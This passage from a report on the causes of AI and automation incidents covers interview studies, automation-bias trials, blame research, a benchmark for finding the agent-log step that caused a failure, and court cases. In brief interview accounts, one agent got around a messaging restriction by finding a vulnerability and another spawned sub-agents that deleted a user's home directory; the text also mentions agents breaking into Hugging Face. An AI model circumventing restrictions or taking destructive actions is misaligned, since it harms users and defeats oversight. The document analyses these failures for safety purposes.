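The interviewee did not explain why the attacks were missing from the model's data. Patrols may record poaching only where they go. If so, the model's predictions would have kept directing them to familiar places, and the new records would have seemed to confirm those predictions. The patrollers were the defence that worked, because they knew the area well enough to disagree with the predictions, whereas a new recruit might have followed the map.

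This account comes from the developer, and the researchers did not interview patrollers. Much of the evidence on conflicting rewards is similarly one-sided, with developers describing the failings of the people who collected their data. Some developers were sympathetic. One founder recalled a health worker who had stopped collecting data carefully because the pay stayed at 3,000 rupees a month however good the work was. But health workers, if interviewed, might also have mentioned unworkable forms or a model that nobody at the clinic had wanted.

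### Alerts that engineers ignore

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 engineers responsible for models in use, in fields from banking to autonomous vehicles. Several worked on-call shifts of a week or two, and they complained most about false alarms. One engineer ignored most alerts, estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and remembered only one time in years when someone had to get up at night to fix a problem. New members of another team were so frightened of their first shift that the team put two people on each rotation, one of them to watch and ask questions.

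Ignoring an alert that matters is an active failure, and a long run of useless alerts is the latent factor that makes it likely.

The engineers also described errors that would have triggered no alert. In one case, a colleague reviewing a large code change noticed that it had reversed the labels in the training data. The engineer who described it thought the error would have reduced accuracy only slightly in use and that, without the review, someone would have found it only by reading the code out of curiosity. Another interviewee considered code review hardly worthwhile because it caught only minor errors. Both may have described their experience accurately, since a defence against rare errors can look useless to someone who has not yet seen it catch one.

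Some latent factors came from staff turnover. Engineers had set limits by hand for what counted as plausible data, and when they left, nobody else knew how to maintain those limits.

Most of those who discussed slow data drift were surprisingly relaxed about it, because they retrained their models often, sometimes every day. Frequent retraining is less helpful to a hospital, because confirming who had sepsis can take weeks, and retraining on unconfirmed diagnoses could teach the model new mistakes. A shop, by contrast, learns within seconds whether a customer clicked on a recommendation. Even in finance, one engineer had to wait at least two weeks for the true outcomes.

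In a later paper, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) write that they had expected deployed models to need little human supervision. Their interviews showed the opposite, so a system's safety depends partly on how many people are available to supervise it and what they know.

### What practitioners thought of safety engineering

Other industries have methods for finding latent factors before an accident. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) showed two of these methods to 30 people at six companies who managed or studied the social and ethical risks of machine learning.

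In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each function could fail. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood, and how hard it would be to detect, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. At the invented triage hospital, the rule for empty fields might score 9 × 6 × 8 = 432, while a frozen screen, which everyone notices, might score 5 × 4 × 1 = 20.

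System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies Leveson's view of accidents. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and ask when each control action would be unsafe. For example, sending a patient to the waiting room is unsafe if nobody has drawn blood, even if every component works.

The interviewees liked the structure of both STPA and FMEA but doubted that their companies would adopt them. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Companies judged product teams by what they launched, and the people who assessed a system could not always act on what they found. One research manager had to build product-testing datasets within a month. Another interviewee found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire system, which STPA requires. An interviewee also said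 that one often cannot tell whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely, and in that case multiplying FMEA's scores only makes a guess look precise.

These were first impressions, based on an introduction to each method of about five minutes, with a car tyre or a new surgical technique as the example, and about ten minutes of discussion. The interviewees also represented only one side of a disagreement. Their work can delay a launch, and they were describing colleagues who, as one put it, "just want to launch the product". Rismani et al. did not set out to interview those colleagues, who might have complained about vague objections that came too late to act on.

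### Interviews with people who build agents

The three main interview studies so far date from 2020 to 2022, before companies began using AI agents widely. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 agents in regular or trial use (*Measuring Agents in Production*). In the survey, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Only 31 respondents answered the question about checking the agent's results, and 23 of them (74%) relied on people to do it.

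Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). Such answers are hard to get for many tasks. One team, whose agent handled insurance approvals, learned of mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients. Human reviewers were therefore often the main defence both before and after release. A shortage of reviewers could weaken both checks at once, which would be a common-cause failure.

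Pan and colleagues chose to study teams with successful deployments, and company policy kept some teams from taking part. The sample includes few teams that had withdrawn a failed agent, so the teams studied are probably more careful than the industry as a whole.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who were building agents for software engineering. They worked at 12 organisations, 15 of them at large technology companies, and were interviewed between February and May 2026. Eighteen said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's work was good. On safety, one said that everyone knew the work was dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

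Two interviewees described accidents. In one, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In the other, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. No one has independently verified these accounts, but the interviews ended before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in cannot have influenced what the interviewees said.

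The interviewees also identified two latent factors that an agent's logs would probably not reveal:

- **Updates by the supplier.** A company that provides the underlying model can change it, and the agent then behaves differently although the team has altered nothing. Some teams in the 2025 interviews kept old models running for this reason.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** The reason for an odd piece of code is often only in a developer's memory. A new employee would ask, but an agent can use only what someone has written down. Its log may record everything it read without showing what was missing.

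In a follow-up survey of 80 agent builders, about 81% of those who gave a rating thought it effective to enforce the most important limits through permissions and human approval instead of written instructions to the agent. The survey did not test whether this works. Lyu and colleagues selected the six challenges they reported from the 23 they had found, partly for their novelty, so these six may not be the most common.

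There appear to be no comparable interviews about incident response and safety culture at the largest AI developers. The closest substitutes are accounts from individuals, such as the two OpenAI employees who told *The New York Times* that they had warned executives about poor monitoring.

### Surveys of managers

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for an agent's mistakes. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a survey of more than 1,000 of them by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Roughly a quarter blamed the employee who had used the tool, another quarter blamed that employee's manager, and another quarter blamed the risk team. About one in ten held the vendor responsible, and a similar number did not know.

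This does not show that any one company is confused, because each could have a clear rule that differs from the others'. To find out, researchers would have to ask an employee, a manager and a risk officer at the same company separately. If each named one of the others, nobody might consider it their job to stop a misbehaving agent, and that would be a latent factor. The survey question was who should be responsible, not what caused the error or whom a court would hold liable.

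Entrepreneur also repeats a story from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and so has an interest in drawing attention to employees' mistakes. In the story, an employee at a large US retailer made a mistake in a bot's instructions, and the bot sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The retailer had also let the bot message customers for hours before anyone stopped it.

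IBM has a commercial interest too, because it sells AI technology and consulting. It commissioned the research firm Censuswide to survey 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in September 2026. According to Market Business News, 80% said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year, and 40% of those organisations had changed their AI governance policy in response.

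The 80% figure does not necessarily mean that AI systems fail often, because IBM counted anything from a wrong decision by an AI system to a security breach, and a large organisation may run hundreds of systems. The figure could even reflect good escalation. An organisation that left its policy unchanged may still have retrained staff or fixed the software. Another result is closer to a latent factor, since 75% of respondents expected agents to have some power to make decisions by 2027, but only 37% said their governance was designed to scale with the use of agents.

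### Observations and opinions about causes

Interviews are good evidence of what people observed, but their opinions about what would have happened otherwise still need checking. Suppose an engineer tells an interviewer that a model failed because a deadline forced the team to skip a test. The engineer knows at first hand about the deadline and the skipped test, but may know little more than an outsider about whether the test would have caught the fault.

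Participants' observations may themselves be unreliable. People with bad experiences may be keener to talk, or their employers may forbid it, so selection could bias the results in either direction. An engineer describing a cascade that took three years to appear has to remember what the team knew at the start, after learning how the project ended. Someone who chose a poor dataset has a reason to blame the deadline. Anonymity makes it safer to criticise an employer but prevents readers from checking the criticism.

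Interviewers can also influence the answers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports consultations with 42 AI risk and safety professionals, who were asked how they monitored incidents and how useful the paper's proposed classification would be. Respondents may rate a proposal more favorably out of politeness when the people who developed it are asking.

Developers of high-stakes AI in 2020, risk specialists in 2022 and agent builders in 2026 all said that organisations put speed or performance ahead of careful work. Their agreement is some evidence that this happens, since they are unlikely to have all invented it. But the interviews include no comparison with teams under less pressure, so they cannot show how many failures this pressure causes.

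Researchers could check some of this testimony against records. One team that Shankar and colleagues interviewed had a tool that counted how often each alert appeared and how often engineers ignored it. These counts are better evidence of alert fatigue than engineers' estimates. On-call engineers also wrote incident reports at the end of their shifts. Researchers could compare those reports with what the same engineers say a year later to see how much their explanations have changed.

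## Experiments on supervision, blame and fault-finding

An engineer who blames a missed alert on overwork may be right, but an interviewer cannot check by rerunning the shift with less work. Experimenters can approximate that test by randomly assigning people to different conditions and comparing their errors. They have done this with people who supervise automated systems and people who judge an accident afterwards. More recently, researchers have tested whether software can find the fault in an AI agent's log.

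### Automation complacency and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other information, whereas automation complacency is a loss of attention. Automation bias produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

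Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, had 24 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at noticing the automation's failures if its reliability was constant than if it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, watching the engines was the only task, and people caught the failures efficiently under both patterns. The lapse therefore depended on having other work to do, and in a real control room the employer decides how much of that there is.

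Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured omission errors among 80 students in a similar simulation. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to read the same gauges themselves.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either. If they are right, a company that replaces an inattentive supervisor should expect similar inattention from the next one. But unlike the Tempe operator, none of the participants in these studies had a television show to watch,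 so the studies explain wandering attention better than a planned distraction.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's diagnostic advice or ignore it. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

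That average covers all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it lost nothing, the others lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

The trial is strong evidence that wrong advice caused the doctors' errors, but it cannot show which working conditions made them vulnerable. The registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggests that increasing cognitive demands may affect decision quality. But both groups had the same number of cases and the same time limit, so the trial did not test whether a longer session would have helped.

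*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust first. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Many deployments also begin with a run of good results before the first serious error. However, every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment does not show how much they contributed to the drop in accuracy.

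### Effects of the display

Designers decide how a screen presents advice long before any doctor sees a patient, and experimenters have varied this presentation directly. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from text and scans. One group had no AI support, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

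| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no advice | Radiologists who gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the model's explanation was also wrong. For the ranked list, the last column counts only the first diagnosis. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion far more often when the model gave a list of alternatives, although a list looks like the more cautious design. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

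Despite the random assignment, the comparison is confounded because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it produced a list, and in four when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists therefore faced different errors, some perhaps more convincing than others. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though this also removed the cases in which the formats differed most. Explanations do not always help. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

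The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose its display by asking staff which they preferred would probably have missed the difference.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to make doctors more careful. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points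 on each. That is roughly half the loss estimated for the 2025 trial, though the doctors and the model were different.

The traffic light gives doctors both a second opinion and a reason to pay attention, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. The traffic light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. If a person inserts a wrong diagnosis, the three other models can still detect it, but a case that misleads ChatGPT may mislead them too, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong answer.

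A study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also found that clinicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. But earlier research cited by Spitzer and colleagues found that suggestions improve accuracy when shown early and hardly at all when shown late. A hospital may therefore have to accept some extra deference to get most of the improvement in accuracy.

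### Errors the doctor would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI assistant may not have copied it. To check for copying, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran the assistant in the background even when the doctor could not see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all with difficult cases. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

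When doctors could see a wrong suggestion from the assistant, 55.8% of their first diagnoses matched it. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, 38.8% still matched. Most of the agreement therefore came from mistakes the doctors would have made anyway, and only about 17 percentage points could be due to seeing the suggestion. That difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), which is unsurprising with 13 doctors.

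The hidden agreement is a common-cause failure, and the cause is an atypical illness. The doctor and the machine will therefore be wrong about the same patient more often than if their errors were independent, even if the doctor never defers to the machine.

Errors can also appear after AI advice without resulting from it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The model had recommended the correct diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases, so a wrong recommendation could explain at most 13 of the changes.

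### From written cases to clinics

The planted errors in these trials were far more frequent than most hospitals would tolerate. They appeared in half of the cases in the two Pakistani trials and in 30% of the mammography cases after the first ten images. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients, but each might be harder to catch, since the early research suggests that people watch a reliable machine less closely. The trials may therefore underestimate complacency. However, a doctor may be more careful with a real patient than with a written case, and may be able to correct a mistake with the help of colleagues, further tests or a second visit.

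A system may not be harmful overall even if people are poor at catching its errors. As a rough example, suppose the advice is wrong in 5% of cases and each wrong recommendation lowers accuracy by 28 points. The loss averages 1.4 points across all cases, and a gain of 1.5 points in the other 95% would offset it. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a system, but not on the assumption that its doctors would catch the errors.

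Evidence from actual care is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs. Accepting a wrong reading is a commission error, and it was much less common here than in the mammography experiment.

Staff can also trust a system too little. Clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics lost confidence in a language model used for decision support after it gave poor advice in a minority of cases, and they then ignored many of its useful recommendations, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Engineers similarly told interviewers that they had learned to dismiss their alerts.

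*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of automation bias in a real-world trial. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but little evidence about rare errors, because a doctor who accepted one wrong statement in a hundred would hardly change the general character of the notes.

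### Judging a decision after its outcome

After an accident, the person judging whether the nurse, operator or manager acted reasonably already knows the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as foreseeable once it is known. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. One group did not learn the outcome, and four others each heard a different one. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

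Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated its probability. A reviewer's promise to disregard the outcome therefore does little to prevent hindsight bias.

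Outcome bias is a related tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested for it in 112 practising anaesthetists. They took 21 real cases of patient harm and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

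When the record is incomplete, a bad outcome can be legitimate evidence of a mistake that nobody wrote down. Some of the anaesthetists may have reasoned this way. But the researchers had invented half of the outcomes, so those outcomes contained no information about the care.

Reviews written after serious harm are the most exposed to both biases, and they are also the ones that companies publish and regulators read. A reviewer who moves from the active failure to the latent factors is still subject to the same bias, because a manager's decision to give one nurse two desks will seem more reckless after a death than after an uneventful winter.

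Companies could reduce the influence of knowing the outcome by hiding it from some of the reviewers. OpenAI, for example, could show outside engineers what its on-call staff saw on 27 June, mixed with similar alerts from runs that ended harmlessly, and ask which runs they would stop. If most would let the June run continue, the advice was an ordinary judgement under the rules of the time. This would not show whether the rules were good, and it would be hard to find engineers who had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in. A company could avoid the second problem by running such panels regularly, including on near misses, before any case becomes famous.

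### Blame shared between people and machines

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car under the shared control of two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame.

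Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this pattern, in which a human takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers who made the same mistakes, and participants blamed the cars more, so the pattern does not come from a general leniency towards machines. People seem to blame a machine less mainly when there is also a human to blame.

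An AI system's output can change how people judge the same human error. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,000 people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI system had detected it, compared with half if the AI had also missed it.

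A radiologist who expects such judgements has a reason to go along with the machine, since an error made in agreement with it would be judged less harshly than an error made by overruling it. Blame could therefore act as a latent factor and encourage the automation bias described above. No trial here tested this directly. An experimenter could test it by telling half of the doctors, before they see any advice, that a panel will review every case in which they overrule the AI.

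All three studies used short written stories, and participants had neither the time nor the evidence that a real inquiry would have. The results are therefore better evidence of how people first react, such as a manager reading an incident summary the next morning, than of what a trained investigator would conclude.

### Finding the decisive error in an agent's log

Software might be a fairer investigator than a person because it has no reputation to protect and can read a long log quickly. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When to test this. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together on questions that often require searching the web or reading files. For each failure, three experts recorded which agent was responsible and at which step.

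In a failed run, the pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones following correctly. If there are several such pairs, the earliest counts as the principal cause.

Suppose the hospital agent that marked two hundred test results as "reviewed" had these steps in its log: it read its instructions at step 1, wrote the summaries at steps 2 to 13, and called the function that marks results at step 14. If it had saved a draft at step 14 instead, no result would have left the doctors' lists, so the decisive error is (agent, 14).

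Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through the steps in order until it saw an error, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The table gives the results when the model did not know the right answer to the original question. In each cell, the first figure is for automatically designed systems, whose logs had at most ten steps, and the second is for a hand-built system with logs of up to 130 steps.

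| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% / 12% | 19% / 4% |
| Whole log at once | 51% / 53% | 14% / 4% |
| One step at a time | 26% / 33% | 15% / 9% |
| Repeated halving | 30% / 36% | 17% / 7% |

Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent, but on the short logs every method found the step less often than random guessing did. On the longest logs, accuracy in finding the step was close to zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, were not consistently better.

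These models are all old by 2026 standards, and better methods soon followed. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues had a model work through explicit counterfactuals and reported finding the right step in 47% of the short logs and 29% of the long ones. Investigators already rely on such help from models, as Wijk and colleagues did with the OpenAI transcripts. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), Li, Hays and colleagues let language models label failures cheaply but still require some verified labels to correct the models' mistakes. Their method estimates how likely a new type of failure is but does not assign responsibility for it.

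The experts found the task hard too. They spent about 84 hours labeling the failures, roughly 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussion. A model's answer may therefore be correct even when it differs from the label.

### Causes that no log entry contains

Who&When can identify only active failures, because every possible answer is an agent and a step. Even a perfect score would leave the latent factors undiscovered. The hospital agent's permission to alter records can't be an answer, because somebody granted it before step 1 and the definition leaves everything before the chosen step unchanged. The deadline for clearing the backlog is excluded for the same reason.

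Annotators also had to choose a single agent, even if none had made an obvious mistake. If several had made mistakes, they had to choose the one whose mistake was most serious. When a task has no solution, like many of those OpenAI gave its agents in July 2026, no corrected action can make the run succeed, so there is no decisive error under the formal definition, but annotators would still have to choose an agent to hold responsible. A company that used such labels to decide what to repair could retrain an agent when the fault was in the test.

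The results are more useful when added up over many failures. GPT-4o was often wrong about single failures of the hand-built system, but all three methods agreed with the experts on which agent caused the most failures. If the web-browsing agent keeps failing, engineers have a reason to examine its tools and instructions, though a person still has to identify the underlying deficiency.

Finding a latent factor takes more than activity logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. In one of its examples, a customer-service agent looks up each customer's orders before giving advice. At busy times, a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone reading only the log might blame the agent for the poor answer, but the tool's documentation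 would explain why the agent couldn't look up the orders.

Engineers could also extend the counterfactual test from actions to conditions. For the hospital agent, they could restore the original records in a copy of the system and run the same job 100 times with the manual that uses "reviewed" in two senses, then 100 times with a corrected manual. If the agent marked results falsely in 12 runs with the first manual and two with the second, they could estimate how much the ambiguous word contributed. They would need to repeat the job because an agent may act differently each time. Engineers can vary permissions, tools, instructions and time limits in the same way, but they can test a shortage of staff to check the agent's work only if the people who do the checking take part in the experiment.

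## Court decisions, penalties and reporting rules

Engineers can rerun an agent's job 100 times to estimate how much one condition contributed to a mistake, but prosecutors, judges and juries have to assign responsibility after a single event whose outcome they already know. Their decisions have varied widely. In Tempe, only the operator faced criminal charges. Cruise paid federal penalties for inaccurate reports rather than for its software, and a Florida jury split the fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla.

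### The operator's conviction in Tempe

Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, reviewed the Tempe case because prosecutors in Tempe's own county had worked with Uber before. In a one-page letter of 4 March 2019, she concluded, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She recommended that an expert analyse the crash video to establish what the operator in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety management months later, and prosecutors still did not charge the company.

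Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The court can reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. Under Arizona law endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so she formally admitted recklessness. But a plea bargain is weak evidence of the defendant's state of mind, because the defendant makes the admission in exchange for a lighter charge.

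The plea also left a factual dispute unresolved. Vasquez had told the NTSB's investigators that she was using the tablet. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, the distraction came partly from her employer. A trial would have tested this account against the video and phone records.

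At the sentencing, Vasquez's lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Both statements are true, and the second employee would have mattered because people are bad at watching the road alone for hours.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so the company faced some consequences, but a settlement does not require anyone to establish what went wrong. Vasquez was also treated very differently from her colleagues. Uber had caught other operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed only half of them, though some may have behaved much as she did when nobody happened to be crossing the road.

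### Cruise's penalties for incomplete reports

After the San Francisco accident in October 2023, Cruise had to report to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within a day and again after ten days. NHTSA's form requires "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out of both reports and first described it in an update on 3 November. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for these omissions under NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

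In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case for three years, on condition that Cruise set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. NHTSA had held the full video since 3 October, the day of the first report, so Cruise's offence was leaving the dragging out of its written account and then not correcting it.

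Neither penalty was for the rule that made the car pull over with a woman underneath it, probably in part because a false report is much easier to prove than a bad design. An official can check the report against the video. Punishing the pull-over rule would require a standard that the rule violated, and Exponent had found no fault in the hardware or software. But NHTSA's order left open a separate investigation of the driving system.

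The order's other terms are more useful for finding latent factors than the fine. Every 90 days Cruise had to give NHTSA:

- the number of its vehicles and the miles they drove in each postal area;
- a summary of each material software update;
- traffic violations, including those for which nobody had issued a ticket;
- the benchmarks it used to judge safety, including any that would require it to reduce its operations.

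The mileage measures use, which incident databases don't record, and the last item is close to a leading indicator. But the order covered only one company after one accident, for a base term of two years. If every robotaxi company filed the same reports, NHTSA could compare each company with the others.

Prosecutors were lenient with Cruise partly because it had published the findings of its internal investigation, which rewards openness about causes. But they also gave it credit because the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. A company that reads this will learn that dismissals count as a remedy, even if the conditions in which those employees worked have not changed.

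### Dividing fault by percentage: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

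In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the two main theories of what was wrong with the car, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for and that it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. Both alleged flaws are latent factors, and McGee's search for his phone was the active failure. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misleads people about what the system can do.

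CBT News reports that Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus a combined $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs earlier and was not a defendant.

The percentages determine who owes what and shouldn't be read as measurements of causation. McGee's distraction was necessary for the crash. If the jury was right about the design, a car that did not allow Autopilot on that road, or that detected that the driver wasn't watching, might have prevented it. When two conditions are each necessary for a crash, nobody can calculate that one of them caused two-thirds of it.

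The split would have had a very different effect if McGee had been the one hurt. In most US states, according to Marquette University Law School, a driver who is 67% at fault collects nothing from the manufacturer. In states that only reduce the award by his share of fault, a driver who lost $10 million would get $3.3 million. If the jury had put his share at 49%, he would get $5.1 million in either group of states. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so the same design could cost Tesla almost nothing in one crash and $243 million in another, depending on whether a bystander was there, which gives the company a poor incentive to fix a latent factor.

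#### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The plaintiffs answered in September that jurors had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). In effect, the two sides disagree about the stop rule, with Tesla wanting the court to stop at the driver and the plaintiffs wanting it to consider why he thought he could look away.

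The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, filed a brief supporting Tesla on the punitive damages alone. The foundation points out that the plaintiffs tried the case under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer answerable for a defective product whether or not it was careless, and says the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. But Hanson Bridgett (2025) quotes the jury instruction, which defined gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounted to conscious disregard for people's lives and safety. Jurors who followed that instruction must have found something of that kind, even though they did not record which facts persuaded them.

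The brief gives three reasons why a manufacturer should not face punitive damages, and they apply well beyond cars.

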